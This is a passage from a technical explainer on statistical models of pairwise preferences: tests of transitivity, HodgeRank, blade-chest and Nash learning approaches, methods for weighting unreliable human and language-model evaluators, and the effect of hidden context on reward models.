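Fang and colleagues point out that every model based on score differences implies the strong form. In these models, p(X, Y) = F(s(X) − s(Y)), where F is a curve that rises with the gap in scores and equals one half when the gap is zero. If p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z) are both at least one half, then the gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z are both at least zero. The gap between X and Z is their sum, so it is at least as large as either one, and p(X, Z) is therefore at least as large as both p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z). This holds for any such curve, including Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry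 model.

The running example satisfies the weak form but not the strong one. A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so the strong form requires A to beat C at least 90% of the time. A actually beats C 60% of the time, so no choice of curve can fit all three figures. Data can also satisfy the strong form without fitting the Bradley–Terry model. If A beat B, B beat C and A beat C 60% of the time each, the strong form would hold, but Bradley–Terry would require A to beat C 69% of the time, because odds multiply in that model.

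A chi-square test shows how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits the example. The model's predictions differ from the observed results by 13.6 wins out of 100 on every pair. Squaring each difference and dividing by the variance the model predicts gives 7.4 for A against B, 9.5 for A against C and 10.3 for B against C, for a total of about 27. With three observed shares and two free scores, the test has one degree of freedom. If the model were true, the total would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time and would reach 27 about once in five million samples. The majorities contain no cycle, so checking for cycles would not have revealed the poor fit.

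### Do people's preferences run in circles?

The best-known evidence for circular preferences comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), in which Tversky set out to produce them. He had noticed that a sensible rule of thumb could lead to a cycle. An employer might care most about intelligence but choose the more experienced applicant when IQs differ by 3 points or less. Three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, each with less experience than the one before. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

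Tversky tried to trigger this kind of reasoning with five gambles. The chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to prefer the better odds when the gambles were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had each choose 20 times between each pair of gambles. One student picked the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time for neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test.

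Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged this conclusion in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They cite a 1985 reanalysis in which Iverson and Falmagne found that Tversky's test used the wrong reference distribution and that only one student's violation was significant under the right one. They also argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that the person ever had circular preferences. Their example is a professor who always picks the nearest of three meeting places and teaches in a different building on each of three days. If the places rank A, B, C by distance on one day, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third, her majority choices form a cycle (Condorcet's paradox), although her preferences on each day are consistent.

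Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether each choice could come from some complete ranking, which may change from one choice to the next. If so, then for any three items

p(X, Y) + p(Y, Z) − p(X, Z) ≤ 1.

This holds because the probability that X ranks above Y and Y above Z is at least p(X, Y) + p(Y, Z) − 1, and X ranks above Z whenever both are true. With up to five items, any choice probabilities that satisfy all these inequalities can come from a mixture of rankings.

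Six of Tversky's students broke at least one of the inequalities, but only one did so significantly. Among 107 datasets that pooled the choices of many people, four showed significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 results were significant, both from the same person. The test was fairly sensitive, detecting about 77% of randomly chosen violations in simulations.

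These results support the view that people's preferences are consistent, but they don't show that one score per item is enough to describe their choices. The professor's choices form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce, whatever her reasons. The running example also passes this test, since 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.6 is only 0.9.

Later experiments on individuals have had mixed results. *Risky decision making* (2016) found very few people, if any, with truly intransitive preferences. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern. Three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes, can illustrate the paradox they drew on. Lottery X pays 2, 4 or 9, Y pays 1, 6 or 8, and Z pays 3, 5 or 7. X pays more than Y with probability 5/9, and the same is true of Y over Z and Z over X. Anyone who always picks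 the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Individual cycles seem to be real, but they may be rare unless an experimenter designs the choices to produce them.

Failures of the strong form look much more common when researchers pool many people's choices. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) checked every set of three items in part of a collection of sushi rankings. All the sets satisfied the weak form, but only 69% satisfied the strong form. This count doesn't allow for sampling error, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

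*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reports results from a snack experiment that closely resemble the running example. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Chocolate may be hard to compare with fruit, or some people may simply prefer fruit. Si found that differences in taste were enough to explain the failures of score models in this experiment and in another on image similarity, but that they could not explain every possible failure. For example, no mixture of people who each followed a score model could produce shares of 90%, 90% and 60% for the same three pairs, but one person who found the last pair hard to compare could.

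Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so data may pass simply because there are too few comparisons. The test in Toyoda (2026), *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that weak transitivity fails and checks whether the data rule this out. In the running example, the smallest change that breaks weak transitivity is to make A and C equally likely to win. This gives a test statistic of 4.03, just short of the 4.23 needed at the 5% level. So 300 comparisons are enough to reject the Bradley–Terry model overwhelmingly, but not quite enough to confirm that the majorities contain no cycle. Toyoda tried the test only on simulated data, and it requires equal numbers of comparisons for every pair.

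*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of the Bradley–Terry model. With enough data, such a test can reject the model for errors too small to matter, as happened with the Chatbot Arena votes. The size of the misfit is therefore more useful to know than whether it is statistically significant.

### Splitting results into scores and circles

HodgeRank, a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, measures the misfit by splitting pairwise results into a part that scores can explain and a circular part. In the running example, the log odds are log 1.5 = 0.41 for A over B, log 9 = 2.20 for B over C, and −0.41 for C over A. If scores explained everything, they would add up to zero, because going round the loop adds and subtracts each score once. They add up to 2.20. Dividing this equally among the three pairs gives a circular part of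 0.73 for each, and scores explain the rest.

| Pair | Observed log odds | Explained by scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −1.14 | 0.73 |

The scores are 0.27 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.87 for C, so B ranks first. A's majority over B comes entirely from the circular part. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the observed log odds, so the scores account for 69% of the total and the circular part for 31%. The circular part can therefore be large even when the majorities contain no cycle.

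With more items, HodgeRank finds the scores that minimise the squared errors in the log odds. The part that the scores don't fit consists of loops of three items and, if some pairs are missing, longer loops that can't be built from three-item loops. The calculation is fast, but small samples can produce records such as 3–0, which have infinite log odds. The analyst must then add imaginary results first or use another measure, such as the average margin of victory.

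Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, use the same idea to build a statistical test for numerical results such as point margins. For each pair, they square the difference between the average result and the gap in fitted scores, weight it by the number of comparisons, and then sum over all pairs. In simulations, their tests detected circular patterns much more often than Kendall and Smith's classical test. They also found persistent circular patterns among American basketball teams.

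The test cannot detect anything if the comparison graph has no loops, as in a chain or a star, because some set of scores will fit any results perfectly. A researcher who chooses such a design to save money therefore cannot check whether one score per item is enough.

### What a fitted model recovers when it is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. There must be a positive number h for each item such that, for every pair that evaluators compare,

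(odds that i beats j) = h(i) / h(j).

The score of i is then log h(i). For reward models, h can depend on the prompt as well as the response. This is the product rule extended to loops of any length. In the running example, the odds around the loop multiply to 9 instead of 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.20, the value from HodgeRank.

A developer can guarantee this by drawing the winning and losing responses to each prompt independently, for example by taking winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one. A response that is three times as common among winners as among losers then has h = 3. If the developer instead makes each winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because dependent data can still satisfy the condition on the odds.

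When the condition fails, maximum likelihood still gives an answer, and Pukdee and colleagues prove what that answer is. Suppose q(i, j) is the share of all comparisons that are between i and j, p is the true win probability and p̂ is the model's. The expected log loss is

Σ q(i, j) × [−p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)],

where the sum runs over pairs. The expression in brackets is the unavoidable loss plus the KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities. Only the divergence depends on the scores, so the best scores are those that minimise its average. With enough data, the fit therefore approaches the closest possible Bradley–Terry model, where each pair counts in proportion to how often evaluators compared it.

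The researchers checked this by simulating choices from a true Bradley–Terry model and from a distorted version whose closest Bradley–Terry fit was the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were near their target in both cases, but the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the true model and 6.6 for the distorted one. More data can remove the error in the scores, but not the part of the forecasting error that comes from using the wrong model.

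The fit weights pairs by how often they appear, so changing which pairs evaluators see can change the ranking. Suppose the win probabilities in the running example stay the same, and evaluators still compare A with C and B with C 100 times each, but they compare A with B more often.

| Comparisons of A with B | Fitted A over B | Fitted A over C | Fitted B over C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 74% | 76% | B, A, C |
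| 150 | 50% | 75% | 75% | A and B tied, then C |
| 1,000 | 58% | 78% | 72% | A, B, C |

If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the extra comparisons would only make the scores more precise. Here they change which item comes first, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not reverse the change. Anyone who decides which pairs to show can therefore influence the ranking without altering any votes. This can also happen by accident, for example when an active learning method concentrates on close contests. If evaluators have compared every pair, an analyst can avoid the problem by giving each pair equal weight, which produces the Borda order, but there is no equally simple remedy when some pairs are missing.

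### Models that allow cycles

The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims introduced in 2016, is a compromise between one score per item and a separate probability for each pair. In its simplest form, each item has a "blade" x, for attack, and a "chest" y, for vulnerability. The log odds that i beats j are

x(i) × y(j) − x(j) × y(i).

If every item has y = 1, this is the difference between two scores, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If y varies, the model can produce cycles. We can draw each item as an arrow from the origin to the point (x, y). Item i usually beats j if the shorter turn from i's arrow to j's is anticlockwise. Three evenly spaced arrows therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each arrow is 1.6 units long, each item beats the next about 90% of the time.

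The table of log odds in this model has rank two, meaning two numbers per item are enough to generate it. Higher ranks use more numbers per item and can represent more complicated patterns. With 100 items, a rank-two model has 197 free parameters, compared with 99 for Bradley–Terry and 4,950 for a model with a separate probability for each pair. A rank-two model fits any three-item table exactly, including the one in the running example, so it can only be tested with four or more items.

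A model with cycles can improve forecasts, but it doesn't give a ranking by itself. One natural choice is the order that maximises the product of p(i, j) over all pairs in which i ranks above j. This is a version of Kemeny's problem in which reversing a majority costs its log odds, and it is NP-hard in general. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, show that it is easy if the log odds have rank two. Their method, CloseSort, has three steps:

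1. Draw each item's arrow from the origin.
2. Add a closing arrow, which is the negative of the sum of all the others.
3. Start at the closing arrow and list the items in the order in which an anticlockwise sweep meets them.

In the earlier cycle, A beats B 60–40, B beats C 70–30 and C beats A 65–35. One set of arrows that reproduces these results has B at 0 degrees, C at 90, A at 218 and the closing arrow at 246. Sweeping anticlockwise from the closing arrow gives the order B, C, A, which is also the Kemeny ranking.

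If we lay the arrows end to end in some order, starting with the closing arrow, they form a polygon. Twice its area, counted as negative where the path runs clockwise, equals the sum of the log odds for all pairs in that order. The area is largest when the arrows are sorted by direction, which makes the polygon convex, so sorting them gives the order with the largest sum. Sorting is fast. With 18 items, CloseSort took 52 millionths of a second, while an exact general method took 0.44 seconds.

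Tables of real data rarely have exactly rank two, so analysts must first find the closest table that does. The researchers tested this on 3,600 small tables, each of which recorded how one AI judge rated seven AI systems on five questions. Cycles appeared in 1,249 of the tables (34.7%). The judges scored each answer separately, so cycles could arise only when the researchers combined the questions, as in Condorcet's paradox. With just five questions, many of these cycles may be due to chance. The rank-two approximation kept a cycle in only 103 of the 1,249 tables.

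In tables with cycles, CloseSort's orders fell short of the optimum by 44% less than Borda's. Copeland's rule did better than CloseSort in tables without cycles and slightly better overall. CloseSort also needs data on every pair, which rules out many practical uses. The extra flexibility seems worthwhile only where there is good evidence of a strong circular pattern.

For chatbot responses, developers can replace the reward model with a general preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that an evaluator prefers one to the other. It can represent cycles because it doesn't assign scores. But comparing ten responses with each other takes 45 runs of the network instead of ten, and unless the design prevents it, the result may depend on which response comes first. The network in *Beyond Bradley–Terry Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025)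 runs only once per response. It gives each response a short list of numbers, and a formula like the blade-chest one then combines the lists of any two responses.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Without scores, developers can't train a model to produce high-scoring responses, so they need another goal. Munos and colleagues proposed one in 2024, called Nash learning from human feedback. They treat training as a game between two language models that answer the same prompt, where each model's payoff is the probability that an evaluator prefers its response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither model can increase its payoff by changing only its own strategy. Because the game is symmetric, evaluators prefer an equilibrium model's response at least half the time on average, whichever model it plays against.

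If the possible responses are the three items in the cycle above, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery, which picks A 4/9 of the time, B 3/9 and C 2/9. In the running example, A is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium is always to answer A. RLHF would favour B, which has a higher Bradley–Terry score than A. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, RLHF gives B about 81% of the time and A about 19%. Whether Nash learning is an improvement here depends on whether one sides with Condorcet or Borda in their old dispute.

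In practice, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty, as in RLHF. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, but it also means the trained model may lose slightly more than half the time to an opponent that differs more from the starting model.

The method is harder to train than RLHF because the opponent keeps changing. In the cycle, the best reply to a model that mostly answers A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Training each model only to beat the last one could repeat this cycle forever, so the algorithm has to average over past models or limit each step in some other way. Each update also needs responses from both players and a run of the preference model on the pair.

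Unlike scores, Nash learning doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. People who ask the same question may also get different kinds of answers because the equilibrium is randomized. Errors in the learned preferences affect Nash learning just as much as RLHF.

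## How is the reliability of each evaluator estimated?

Some evaluators make far more mistakes than others, and counting all choices equally lets the careless evaluators make the result less accurate. If the records show who made each choice, analysts can estimate how reliable each evaluator is and weight the choices accordingly. The usual methods assume that everyone is trying to judge the same quality and that people differ only in care and skill. Under that assumption, analysts can assess evaluators by comparing them with one another, without knowing any right answers.

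### Two models of an unreliable evaluator

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each evaluator k a probability η(k) of agreeing with the true preference. Under their model, CrowdBT, evaluator k prefers item i to item j with probability

η(k) × σ(s(i) − s(j)) + (1 − η(k)) × σ(s(j) − s(i)),

where s is an item's latent score and σ is the logistic function. If η is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If η is 0.5, the evaluator might as well flip a coin, and below 0.5 the evaluator tends to pick the worse item, perhaps after misreading the question. Even someone with η = 1 will sometimes pick the lower-scoring of two close items. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) makes the same point about a similar model, in which full reliability means judging carefully and not always being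 right.

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) takes the other main approach, which is to give each evaluator their own level of noise. In its logistic form, the win probability is

σ(γ(k) × (s(i) − s(j))).

The multiplier γ(k) is the evaluator's discrimination, or how sensitive their choices are to differences in quality. It plays the same role as attention in Xing's model, except that each evaluator, rather than each comparison, has its own value.

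The two models' predictions differ most for easy pairs. An evaluator with γ = 0.5 and one with η = 0.765 both choose the better item 62% of the time when the gap in scores is 1. When the gap is 4, the first is right 88% of the time and the second only 76%, because in CrowdBT an evaluator's error rate never falls below 1 − η. CrowdBT therefore suits people who sometimes click without looking, and the discrimination model is better for those who look but miss fine differences.

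### The estimation loop

Neither the scores nor the reliabilities are known at the start, so analysts estimate them in turn. With the discrimination model, the steps are as follows:

1. Set every γ to 1 and fit the scores. These are the ordinary Bradley–Terry scores.
2. Hold the scores fixed and find each evaluator's γ. This is a logistic regression with the score gap as its only input. If y is 1 when the evaluator chose i and 0 when they chose j, the solution makes the sum of (s(i) − s(j)) × (y − predicted probability) over that evaluator's comparisons equal to zero.
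3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and refit the scores. For each item, the sum over evaluators of γ(k) × (actual wins − expected wins) must be zero, so a surprising win counts for more if a reliable evaluator awarded it.
4. Rescale the numbers to a fixed convention, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each compare three chatbots, X, Y and Z, on 20 questions per pair.

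| | X over Y | X over Z | Y over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Ben | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Cara | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

If everyone counts equally, Y comes first with 73 wins to X's 72. The loop gives the following results, with the average reliability held at 1 and the scores summing to zero.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z |
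|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | −0.59 |
| Round 1 | 1.93 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.24 | −0.68 |
| Round 2 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.22 | −0.65 |

X overtakes Y in the first round because Y's lead came entirely from Cara, whose choices look random. Further rounds change almost nothing.

Weighting also makes the scores more precise. For items of similar quality, the information in a comparison grows with the square of the evaluator's discrimination, as it does with attention. For evaluators with reliabilities of 2, 1 and 0, the weighted estimate is as precise as an unweighted estimate from two thirds more comparisons, if the reliabilities are already known. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for large samples, provided that evaluators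 differ in reliability and the model is correct.

Unlike the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood, this one can have several peaks, so the loop may stop at a poor solution. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds an auxiliary variable for each comparison, so that steps 2 and 3 can be solved with exact formulas. Its algorithm never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it may also miss the highest peak.

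### Scale, direction and contrary evaluators

Doubling every score and halving every reliability γ leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so analysts have to fix the scale as well as the zero point. Shejole and colleagues fix the spread of the scores. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, instead make the reliabilities multiply to 1. They prove that, once the scale and zero point are fixed, the scores and reliabilities have a unique solution if all reliabilities are positive and at least two items differ in quality. If all items were equally good, the choices would not show how reliable any evaluator is.

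Requiring positive reliabilities matters because reversing the sign of every score and every γ also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Without this requirement, the assumptions that most people are right and that most people are wrong fit the comparisons equally well. CrowdBT has the same problem, since replacing each η with 1 − η and reversing the sign of every score leaves its probabilities unchanged.

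Once the direction is settled, an evaluator who picks the worse item 90% of the time tells us as much as one who picks the better item 90% of the time, because we can reverse the first evaluator's answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by simulating 4,000 judgements of 100 items by 100 evaluators. The table shows the share of pairs that each method put in the right order.

| Average η | Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT, starting from η = 1 | CrowdBT, starting from five known pairs |
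|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

When the evaluators' average η is 0.50, a plain fit is little better than guessing, but CrowdBT does well because individual evaluators range from reliable to contrary. When most evaluators are contrary, CrowdBT finds a good ranking but in reverse order. Scoring each evaluator on just five pairs with known answers was enough to correct the order.

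The gains were much smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues asked 624 crowd workers which of two texts was harder to read, and collected 12,728 judgements on 491 documents with known reading levels. CrowdBT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, a discrimination-type model 68.6% and plain Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before ranking the documents gave the lowest accuracy, 66.9%. The workers were already fairly reliable, and CrowdBT estimated that about half of them were perfectly so.

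### Too few judgements per person

Each evaluator adds a parameter, and only that person's choices provide direct evidence about it. In the example, Cara made 60 judgements. Even if we knew the true scores exactly, the 95% interval for her reliability would run from about −0.6 to 0.6. With only six judgements, it would run from about −2 to 2, and we could barely distinguish her from Ann. Crowd workers often make few judgements, and those in the reading study averaged about 20 each.

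A prior can steady these estimates, as it does the scores of items with few comparisons. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use priors for both items and evaluators in a method called BBQ. It assumes that an evaluator makes an informed choice with probability q and otherwise flips a coin, so the win probability is

q × σ(s(i) − s(j)) + (1 − q)/2.

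BBQ's model is CrowdBT with η = (1 + q)/2. Since q cannot be negative, η cannot fall below 0.5, so BBQ can ignore an evaluator who tends to choose the worse item but cannot reverse their answers.

In each round, BBQ calculates the probability that each choice was informed. Suppose an evaluator's q is 0.8. If the evaluator chose an item that informed evaluators pick 90% of the time, the probability is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10) = 0.88. If they chose its opponent, it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10) = 0.44. Ignoring the priors, the evaluator's new q is the average of these probabilities across their choices. BBQ updates the item strengths with Zermelo's formula, weighting each win by the probability that the choice was informed.

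Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on eight sets of human judgements. In one, 112 people compared the output of 28 image-compression models, making about 36 judgements each. Fifty of them had passed checks of their eyesight and screens. The researchers repeatedly resampled the evaluators and counted how often each method's top model matched the top model in a reference ranking.

| Evaluators | CrowdBT | Bradley–Terry with a prior | BBQ |
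|---|---|---|---|
| All 112 | 85.3% | 75.1% | 99.3% |
| 50 screened | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 62 unscreened | 33.2% | 24.3% | 61.9% |

BBQ helped a lot with unscreened evaluators but hardly at all with screened ones. Screening worked about as well as modelling, bringing the plain method from 75% to 99% with half the data. The benefit was also mostly at the top of the ranking. With all 112 people, all three methods had a rank correlation of 0.924 to 0.927 with the reference. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.

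### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human evaluators with language models, which are cheaper and can judge thousands of pairs. Xu and colleagues argue that a discrimination parameter suits these judges better than CrowdBT does, because these models rarely prefer the worse answer systematically but differ in how well they notice small differences between answers.

Xu and colleagues fit the discrimination model by maximum likelihood and derive confidence intervals for the scores. In simulations with judges of varying reliability, their 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals from a plain Bradley–Terry fit contained it less often, and their coverage fell further with more data because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

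They then had ten language models judge pairs of answers from 20 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with a ranking from human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.21. Weighting made the intervals around the scores 5% narrower on average, which the researchers count as an advantage, but it also shrank the range of scores by about a third, so the intervals were wider relative to the differences between chatbots. In a separate study, they had to leave out one judge with a reliability near zero because it made the estimates unstable.

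In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a similar model, BT-σ, which divides the score gap by each judge's noise level. It uses the probability a judge gives each answer instead of only its choice. They tested it with eight small language models on news summaries and conversational replies, and measured the rank correlation with human scores.

| Method | Summaries | Conversations |
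|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| BT-σ | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting scores, and weighting the judges added only about 0.01. On summaries, the best single judge did almost exactly as well as the weighted panel of eight, but the panel can be used without human scores to identify the best judge.

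BT-σ's reliabilities seem to measure consistency more than correctness. Across the eight judges, they correlated at 0.90 or higher with freedom from cycles, but only at about 0.7 with agreement with human scores. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would never produce a cycle, and if most judges share this habit, BT-σ will assign higher reliabilities to those that do. Qian and colleagues warn that better agreement does not mean shared biases have been eliminated.

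### Position and group bias

More judgements average out random errors but not a systematic bias, such as the common preference for whichever answer appears first. Qian and colleagues remove this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judgements. If a judge gives A a 70% chance when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, the corrected figure is 60%. Randomising the order needs no extra judgements and stops the bias from favouring any item on average, but the bias then adds noise.

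Another option is to model the evaluator's bias. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) introduced Factor-BT, in which an evaluator sometimes judges the items and sometimes responds only to irrelevant features, such as position on the screen. Suppose someone judges the items 80% of the time and otherwise picks the left-hand one nine times in ten. Between two equally good items, they will choose the left-hand one 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time. If a researcher always puts the new product on the left, a plain Bradley–Terry fit will therefore overestimate its quality.

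Evaluators may also favour or penalise a whole group of items, such as essays in a regional dialect. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes a method for this called bias-aware ranking. According to Shejole and colleagues, the method adds a personal bias θ(k) to evaluator k's perceived score for every item in the group. If θ(k) is −0.5, an essay in the group has a 38% chance of beating an equally good one outside it, but the bias cancels when both essays belong to the group.

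Analysts can use this model to tell whether one evaluator is harsher on the group than another, but not whether evaluators as a whole are biased, because raising the true score of every item in the group by 0.5 and lowering every θ by 0.5 leaves the win probabilities unchanged. They therefore have to assume something about the average bias or use outside evidence, such as judgements of the same essays with the dialect removed.

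### When dissent looks like error

*NUTMEG*'s objection that a minority's valid judgements may be treated as errors applies to all these methods, because they judge people by their agreement with a consensus. In the image study, BBQ's quality estimates for unscreened evaluators had a correlation of 0.72 with their agreement with the final ranking. The method should produce this pattern if the dissenters are careless, but it would also do so if they had different preferences. Xie and colleagues state that they assume dissenters are less reliable, attributing couriers' disagreements about how hard a delivery route is to differences in expertise rather than taste.

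Suppose seven people choose short answers over long ones 90% of the time, and three choose long answers 90% of the time. Short answers win 66% of all comparisons. CrowdBT can explain the data by treating the three as contrary, and it then counts their votes for long answers as evidence for short ones. The fitted preference for short answers rises to as much as 90%. BBQ would ignore the three people, which is less perverse but still leaves their preference out of the result. The loop reinforces the effect, because each round moves the consensus towards the majority and lowers the minority's estimated reliability.

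An evaluator's rate of agreement with the consensus doesn't show whether their disagreements are errors or real differences of opinion. To tell these apart, researchers can ask the same question twice with the order of the answers swapped, and include some questions that have a factual answer.

| Evaluator | Agrees with consensus | Repeats own answer | Passes factual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares majority's values | usually | usually | usually |
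| Careful, has different values | seldom | usually | usually |
| Misreads the question | seldom | usually | seldom |
| Picks at random | half the time | half the time | half the time |
| Always picks the first answer | half the time | never | half the time |

Judging one evaluator's consistency takes a fair number of repeated pairs. Each of the three who like long answers would repeat their choice about 82% of the time, but over ten repeats, someone picking at random would match their own earlier choices at least eight times about 5% of the time. For factual checks without experts, Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers could use pairs on which at least 90% of more than ten evaluators agree. If choices on those pairs depend on taste, the same dissenters will fail this test too.

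Reliability can also vary by subject, since a good judge of prose may be a poor judge of code. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* therefore lets each person's error rate depend on the pair. A dissenter might then lose influence only on the pairs where their values matter, even though those are the pairs where we learn most from their vote about what they want.

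## What can be learned when evaluators want different things?

When evaluators want different things, their choices depend on who they are as well as on what they compare, but a reward model usually receives only the prompt and the responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the model that learns from that judgement. The evaluator's identity is one example. The evaluator's instructions are another, since developers sometimes pool judgements about which answer is more helpful with judgements about which is less harmful. A lapse of attention also counts, so ordinary noise is a special case of hidden context.

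The researchers imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. It asks its customers, most of them from well-off families, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This spares most students a few lines of text, but others lose information they need to afford college.

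### What a pooled fit measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks items by Borda score, whatever the hidden context is. As in any balanced set of comparisons, the order depends only on each item's total wins, not on who supplied them.

In terms of utility, an item's Borda score is the average, across people, of its percentile when each person ranks all the items by utility. Using percentiles discards how strongly each person prefers one item to another. One of the paper's proofs uses a population that happens to produce the same win probabilities as the running example.

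| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

A has by far the highest average utility and beats both other items, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. Suppose the first group values A at 4 instead of 10. Each person's ranking is unchanged, so every choice stays the same, but A's average falls to 2.4 and B now has the highest average utility. No method can distinguish these two populations using only their choices, however much data it has.

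People in this example choose without noise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous choices also fail to reveal the order of average utilities when people choose noisily, under the Bradley–Terry model or any other continuous model.

Borda scores and average utilities give the same order when each person's departures from the average utilities are independent across items and follow the same distribution for every item. Random errors of judgement may meet these conditions, but a taste for short answers does not, because it raises a person's utility for all the short answers at once.

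Shirali and colleagues give an example in which an answer that nobody likes much comes first in the Borda order. One third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The final third value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But if each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3% of the time and so rank first.

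If pairs are not drawn uniformly, the order depends on which responses the dataset contains. In another of their examples, there are two equally common types of people. One type gives three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. DPO ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset, but ranks the first highest when the third makes up 4%. To see how common such reversals might be, the researchers estimated utilities for the answer options in 19 Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda order for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option for 136. These utilities come from a model of how people answer surveys, so the figures only suggest how often this would happen with real comparisons.

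Borda's rule also gives evaluators a reason to lie. In the running example, B has 130 wins, A has 120, and 50 of the 100 voters rank the items A, B, C. If 11 of those 50 pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to 119 wins and A comes first. They need some idea of how others will vote, which a paid rater seldom has. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every non-random voting rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards a false ranking, unless one voter dictates the result.

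### Learning a spread instead of a score

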